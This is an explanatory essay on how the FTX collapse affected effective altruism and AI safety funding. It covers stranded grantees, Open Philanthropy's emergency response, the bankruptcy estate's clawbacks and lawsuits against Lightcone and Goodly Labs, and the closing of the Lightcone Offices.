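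Most of the argument concerned how money would affect its recipients, but the disaster came from the donor, whose exchange turned out to be a fraud. By MacAskill's figures, the two FTX fortunes were about twice the $14 billion behind Open Philanthropy, so the movement was highly exposed to a failure at FTX. *How could we have avoided this*, a forum post written after the collapse, noted that Peter Wildeford had pointed out the risk to the movement's reputation about six months earlier.

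A few people also questioned Bankman-Fried's influence or the source of his money. Carla Zoe Cremer, a critic of the movement, complained to Lewis-Kraus that everyone now had to listen to Bankman-Fried on public policy because he had the money. Rone (2022), in *The Effective Altruism movement is not above conflicts of interest*, argued that relying on very rich donors gave the movement a reason to adopt views that suited them. Rone entered the essay in a contest for criticism of effective altruism. A panelist highlighted it, but it won no prize. Rone didn't predict fraud. One forum commenter came closer, asking before the collapse whether any of the fortune came from fees on scams and money laundering in the crypto markets. The commenter then posted something harsher and deleted it after heavy downvoting. This slightly supports Rosenfeld's fear that the money would discourage criticism.

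### The argument returns with AI money

In December 2025, jenn argued in *The funding conversation we left unfinished* that the collapse had cut this discussion short. Many people working in AI knew about effective altruism and planned to give to its causes, and Anthropic looked likely to make its staff much richer by going public. Its seven co-founders have all pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. According to jenn, the old problems had never gone away, and new money might make them much worse.

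One of jenn's readers worried less about students scamming free trips than about conflicts of interest. Organizations hoping for gifts from people with large stakes in AI companies might avoid calling for a pause in AI development, and grantmakers might avoid funding those that did. The reader suggested that organizations calculate how much of their money came from such donors. This is Rone's argument again, but it bears more directly on AI safety because the donors' wealth depends on the industry the field is trying to make safe.

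Others worried about careers. In 2026 a forum commenter recalled that people had quit their jobs in 2022 to start AI safety organizations, and that funding then fell back to its earlier level with many more people competing for it. The commenter guessed that perhaps hundreds had made sacrifices they would regret without FTX's money, and urged caution about any hard-to-reverse career decision that depended on Anthropic's share sale. An Anthropic employee in the same discussion warned against treating the sale as certain.

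## The freeze, the emergency grants and the demands for repayment, from November 2022

FTX failed because it no longer had the money its customers had deposited. Bankman-Fried and a few colleagues had let his trading firm, Alameda Research, use those deposits to cover its losses and pay for investments, houses, political donations and charity. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy, and Fortune (2024) reported that he was serving a 25-year sentence.

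The Future Fund's staff had resigned the day before the filing. Beckstead and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions" about the legitimacy of the business funding the grants. They gave grantees an email address for questions and promised to answer as well as they could.

The effect on a grantee depended on how much of the money had already arrived. People still waiting for a first payment would probably never get one. People who had received the whole grant could carry on working, but the money might belong to FTX's customers, and a court might order them to return it. People who had received only part of a grant would probably not get the rest, and might have to return what they had.

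Korbinian Kettnaker started a PhD in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022, counting on $158,000 from the fund for his fees and living costs. The grant hadn't come by November, but he expected it before his first end-of-term bill. After FTX collapsed, he never received any of the money, and his college gave him until 31 January to find other funding. He couldn't, so he asked to suspend his studies until the next academic year and left Cambridge on 1 February. Howcroft reported his case for Reuters in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*.

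There seems to be no published total of the fund's unpaid commitments. *U of T prepares to return FTX research grant of nearly US$500K* (Reevely, 2023) reports that the fund's website listed $160 million in grants and investments by September 2022, but that figure includes money recipients already had.

### Why other money didn't fill the gap

Open Philanthropy, the obvious alternative funder, had no money in FTX, but within days of FTX's collapse it paused most new funding commitments for AI risk, biosecurity and building the effective altruism movement.

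Open Philanthropy's grantmakers work with a rough "bar", a standard of value for money that a project has to meet. With FTX gone, many more projects would be competing for Open Philanthropy's money, so it would have to turn down a larger share of them. It also had less to give than a year earlier, partly because Meta's share price had fallen, while the longtermist community was growing and spending more. It didn't know how far to raise the bar and wanted a month or so to decide.

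A month was a long wait for people who had just lost their salaries, but the pause had exceptions. Open Philanthropy honored its existing commitments, protected its core grantees from serious disruption, and kept making some urgent grants, especially small ones, that seemed well above any funding bar it was likely to set. It still expected to spend billions of dollars on longtermist causes over the coming decades.

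Readers of the announcement disagreed about what Open Philanthropy should do. One urged it to spend considerably more over the following year. Another replied that a project didn't deserve support just because FTX had backed it, and preferred three-month exit grants to help people move on. A third argued that only the money was gone, while the people, ideas and vetting remained, so each extra dollar should do an unusually large amount of good. This reader suggested asking the fund's former staff which grants they were most enthusiastic about, and starting with those.

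The third reader's argument is a good reason to spend faster, but not to fund every project. If many good projects lose their funding at once, the best of them will outcompete weaker ones for the remaining money. The reader accepted that the bar for funding had to rise somewhat.

### The emergency call

On 16 November, Open Philanthropy invited affected grantees to apply for help. They could apply if the fund hadn't paid them in full, or if they had received money but wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy also considered less direct losses, such as those of people who had expected a grant from an organization the fund had promised to finance.

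The application was quick to complete. One applicant said the form told people to attach what they had already sent to the Future Fund rather than write anything new. Open Philanthropy judged these applications by the same standard as its other longtermist grants, with some allowance for the benefits of stability, and warned that it might reject a sizeable fraction. It gave priority to urgent requests that clearly seemed to meet that standard, while others could take six weeks or longer.

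Open Philanthropy later reported paying $753,162 to help individual grantees through career transitions, enough for fewer than five grants the size of Kettnaker's. That figure excludes its emergency grants to organizations, which it listed separately. Five months after the call, a reader asked how much Open Philanthropy had paid out and apparently got no answer.

Some organizations raised money from other wealthy donors, which few individual grantees could have done. In 2023, Lightcone received $1 million each from Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, who both made their fortunes in crypto. It also kept the support of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

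### Why grantees were afraid to spend

When a company goes bankrupt, the people managing its estate collect what they can for its creditors, which can include money the company gave away before it failed. A demand for the return of that money is called a clawback. In the United States, payments made in the 90 days before a bankruptcy are the easiest to recover, which for FTX meant payments since about 13 August 2022. The estate could also seek to recover what the law calls fraudulent transfers from the previous two years, a period that covered the Future Fund's entire existence.

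A transfer can be fraudulent even if the recipient did nothing wrong. The estate can try to show either that the payer meant to cheat its creditors or that the payer was insolvent and got nothing of similar value in return, as is usual with a gift. A recipient that has already spent the money on charitable work may have a stronger case, but it isn't guaranteed protection.

A 1998 law protects some donations to charities, but only those from individuals. Lightcone's Oliver Habryka thought Congress should extend it to companies and foundations. A commenter on the EA Forum replied that this wouldn't have helped with FTX, because the law doesn't apply when the donor intended to defraud creditors. The commenter also doubted that charities should get much more protection. If clawbacks reached back only a few months, the owners of a failing company would have a reason to give its money to causes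 they liked before creditors could get it.

The estate published an address for voluntary repayments in December 2022. On 5 February 2023 it asked recipients to return FTX money by the end of the month and said it might sue those who didn't. It was unclear how hard the estate would pursue small grants. Mark Felger, a lawyer, told Howcroft that about a dozen people who had received between $100,000 and $2 million had contacted him. None of those he had spoken to had received a formal demand by April, and many planned to wait.

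Waiting was awkward for people who had taken the money to do a job, because they might later owe whatever they spent, but the work would stop if they didn't spend it. One reader asked Open Philanthropy to promise to cover any clawbacks, which might cost little if the estate rarely sued. Open Philanthropy said it didn't expect to offer this. Another reader explained that such a promise could backfire, because an estate has little reason to sue a penniless graduate student but much more reason if a rich foundation will pay.

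Elizabeth, a freelance researcher, wrote about her decision in Aceso Under Glass' *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite*. She had received $33,000 in the summer of 2022 and had about a fifth of it left when the fraud came to light, at which point she stopped the project. Two years later the deadline for clawbacks passed. Her friends were confident she could keep the money, but she decided it wasn't hers. She emailed the estate for months, got no reply, and planned to give the money to Feeding America, which runs food banks.

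Elizabeth thought people should give up any grant money they hadn't yet spent or earned, unless this would cause them great hardship. She counted taxes and one grantee's costs of moving back home as already spent. A reader agreed about individuals but wanted to be stricter with charities. The reader argued that someone who works for a year on a grant has given up the chance to earn a living elsewhere, whereas a charity that spends a gift on its own mission hasn't lost anything.

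### What the estate got back

| Recipient | Grants or payments from FTX | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Effective Ventures | $26.8 million in 2022 | Repaid an equal sum |
| Center for AI Safety | At least $6.5 million in 2022 | Estate sought a subpoena in October 2023; result unclear |
| Lightcone | About $4 million in 2022 | Returned about half after a lawsuit |
| Goodly Labs | $685,000 in 2022 | Lawsuit still going in February 2026 |
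| University of Toronto | $492,119 grant | Said in February 2023 that it was returning everything |
| Topos Institute | $30,000 grant | Declined the grant and began returning the money in November 2022 |

The Topos Institute, a mathematics research group, had planned to use its regrant for a research retreat. Its *Statement on Topos and the FTX Foundation* (2022), published eight days after the bankruptcy and before the estate had asked for anything, said FTX's actions didn't fit the institute's values. The University of Toronto's grant was for a platform that collects academics' forecasts about social programs. Two other Ontario universities with researchers on the fund's list, Western and Ottawa, didn't tell Reevely whether they would return any money.

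The largest known repayment came from Effective Ventures, a pair of charities, one British and one American, that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and several related projects. The American charity settled for $22.5 million (*Habryka's quick takes*), and the British one repaid $4.2 million. Most of the American charity's FTX money had been for the Centre and Longview Philanthropy, with another $2.5 million for Atlas and about $750,000 for the separately run Long-Term Future Fund.

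In return, the estate gave up its claims to about $2.7 million from 2018 and 2019. A commenter thought the 2018 payments would have been hard to recover because they were more than four years old and Alameda might still have been solvent then. The commenter guessed that Effective Ventures had no good defense for the 2022 money. Habryka guessed that Open Philanthropy was paying for the American settlement. Effective Ventures said only that it had already secured the money and that its projects wouldn't have to contribute.

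The estate first asked the Center for AI Safety, which had run ML Safety Scholars, for information. According to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023), the estate wanted details of FTX's payments to the Center and any contracts between them.

Lightcone had a harder time because it had spent almost all its grants by the time FTX collapsed. In 2023 it ignored some of the estate's messages while Habryka looked for a lawyer. He said every lawyer he interviewed had advised him to wait, and that he later thought waiting was a mistake. Habryka offered the estate about $700,000 of the roughly $900,000 Lightcone had, but the estate rejected the offer without making a counteroffer. In May 2024 the estate sued Lightcone and its parent charity, the Center for Applied Rationality (PacerMonitor, *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality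 et al*, 2024).

The estate claimed about $5 million and said the money had helped buy the Rose Garden Inn, a Berkeley hotel that Lightcone was turning into a conference venue. Habryka said the grants were mostly spent on the Lightcone Offices and its online forums. He said the other $1 million was a deposit that FTX had placed with a title company, and that Lightcone had never owned it.

The suit was over by late 2024. Lightcone had returned about half of its $4 million in FTX grants, or roughly $2 million, and spent roughly $600,000 on lawyers, equal to another 15% of the grants. Tallinn and an affiliated organization provided $1.7 million towards the settlement, mostly as an advance on later donations. Tallinn expects to pay only half of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund's advisers recommend for Lightcone until the deductions total $1.29 million. Much of Lightcone's repayment to FTX's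 creditors therefore came from money that might otherwise have gone to AI safety.

Most grants were too small to justify a lawsuit. An independent examiner found that FTX had made more than 1,200 charitable donations and that the estate had started with the largest. Molly noted in *FTX Examiner Report* that the estate had collected about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits without suing them, and had concluded that the smallest donations weren't worth the cost of pursuing. The estate hadn't said where the cutoff was, and Molly knew of many people with grants under $50,000 who had received letters demanding repayment.

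The estate filed about 30 suits around its November 2024 deadline to sue, according to Keely (2024), in *FTX Targets Scaramucci, PACs, Law Firm In Wave Of Suits*. Some were over political and charitable donations. Molly explained in *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* that most other grantees should now be safe, even those who had received demand letters. The exceptions were people who had signed an agreement giving the estate more time. A grantee in New Zealand added that foreign law might allow more time to sue, but thought the estate was unlikely to pursue a small grant there.

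The organizations the estate sued just before the deadline included Goodly Labs, a nonprofit working on AI. FTX's charitable arm had paid it $500,000 on 8 March 2022 and $185,000 that October, less than four weeks before the bankruptcy. Goodly argued that the estate had no claim because the charitable arm was a separate organization and wasn't bankrupt.

In February 2026 the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware refused to dismiss the main claims. In its *Memorandum Order Regarding Defendant's Motion to Dismiss the Complaint*, the court accepted that, on the estate's account, the money had passed from FTX companies through the charitable arm to Goodly on the same day. It also found a plausible link between the donations and the fraud, because giving to charity made Bankman-Fried look good, which helped hide the theft and attract more investors. That reasoning could apply to almost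 any Future Fund grant.

The judge did dismiss a claim of unjust enrichment because the estate hadn't alleged that Goodly knew about the fraud or did anything wrong, though the estate could ask to amend that claim. The court had to treat the estate's allegations as true at this stage, so Goodly could still win. Nearly four years after the first payment, Goodly still didn't know whether it could keep the money.

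The estate's finances had improved a great deal by then. In October 2024, a court approved a plan to repay customers in full, which according to Fortune (2025) meant the dollar value of their holdings on the day of the bankruptcy. Customers therefore missed out on the later rise in crypto prices. The estate had also sold FTX's stake in the AI company Anthropic for more than $880 million, over twelve times what nonprofits had returned without a lawsuit.

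### The closing of the Lightcone Offices

On 26 January 2023, Lightcone told users of its Berkeley offices that the offices would close on 24 March. Habryka explained that the offices made sense only if the communities around AI safety and effective altruism were roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems. He had doubted this "even before FTX", and the collapse gave his doubts "a substantial boost". He no longer wanted to help these communities grow more or less indiscriminately.

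Lightcone also published a list of his earlier doubts, which he had written in October 2022. He worried that much AI safety research was hard to distinguish from work that made AI more powerful, and that talking about the dangers of advanced AI had made more people want to race to build it. He suspected that a lot of field-building was doing harm. He also thought the offices had strengthened a social hierarchy in the Bay Area, and he regretted giving in to pressure to exclude interesting but slightly awkward people.

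After the collapse, Habryka thought FTX was an extreme case of habits he saw throughout the movement, including carelessness about honesty and a willingness to justify aggressive plans by their expected results. The fraud alone is not enough evidence for such a broad charge, and he said he wasn't confident about the details.

Ben Pace's reasons were more practical. He found it hard to oversee both the offices and the Rose Garden Inn, and an office left little room for experiments once people depended on it. He would have preferred to meet people at a four-day workshop and then invest in the best of them, rather than give every SERI MATS trainee a long stay. He also shared some of Habryka's unease. It seemed to him that more of the newcomers wanted an interesting, well-paid job, and he named FTX, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Centre for Effective Altruism among projects that didn't seem to be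 built on the values he cared about.

Neither of them gave lack of money as a reason, but it must have made the offices harder to keep. Habryka later wrote that Lightcone had run out of money by early 2023 and stayed in the red until about the third quarter. FTX's collapse was therefore one reason among several for the closure, because it deepened doubts Habryka already had and left Lightcone without one of its main funders.

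Lightcone kept the hotel, which it had bought for $16.5 million, and renovated it for about $6 million. Habryka said FTX never paid for the venue directly but had encouraged Lightcone to expand aggressively, so he hadn't planned for it to break even. The hotel opened as Lighthaven and rents space to conferences and training programs. By late 2024, Habryka expected event income to cover its costs in 2025.
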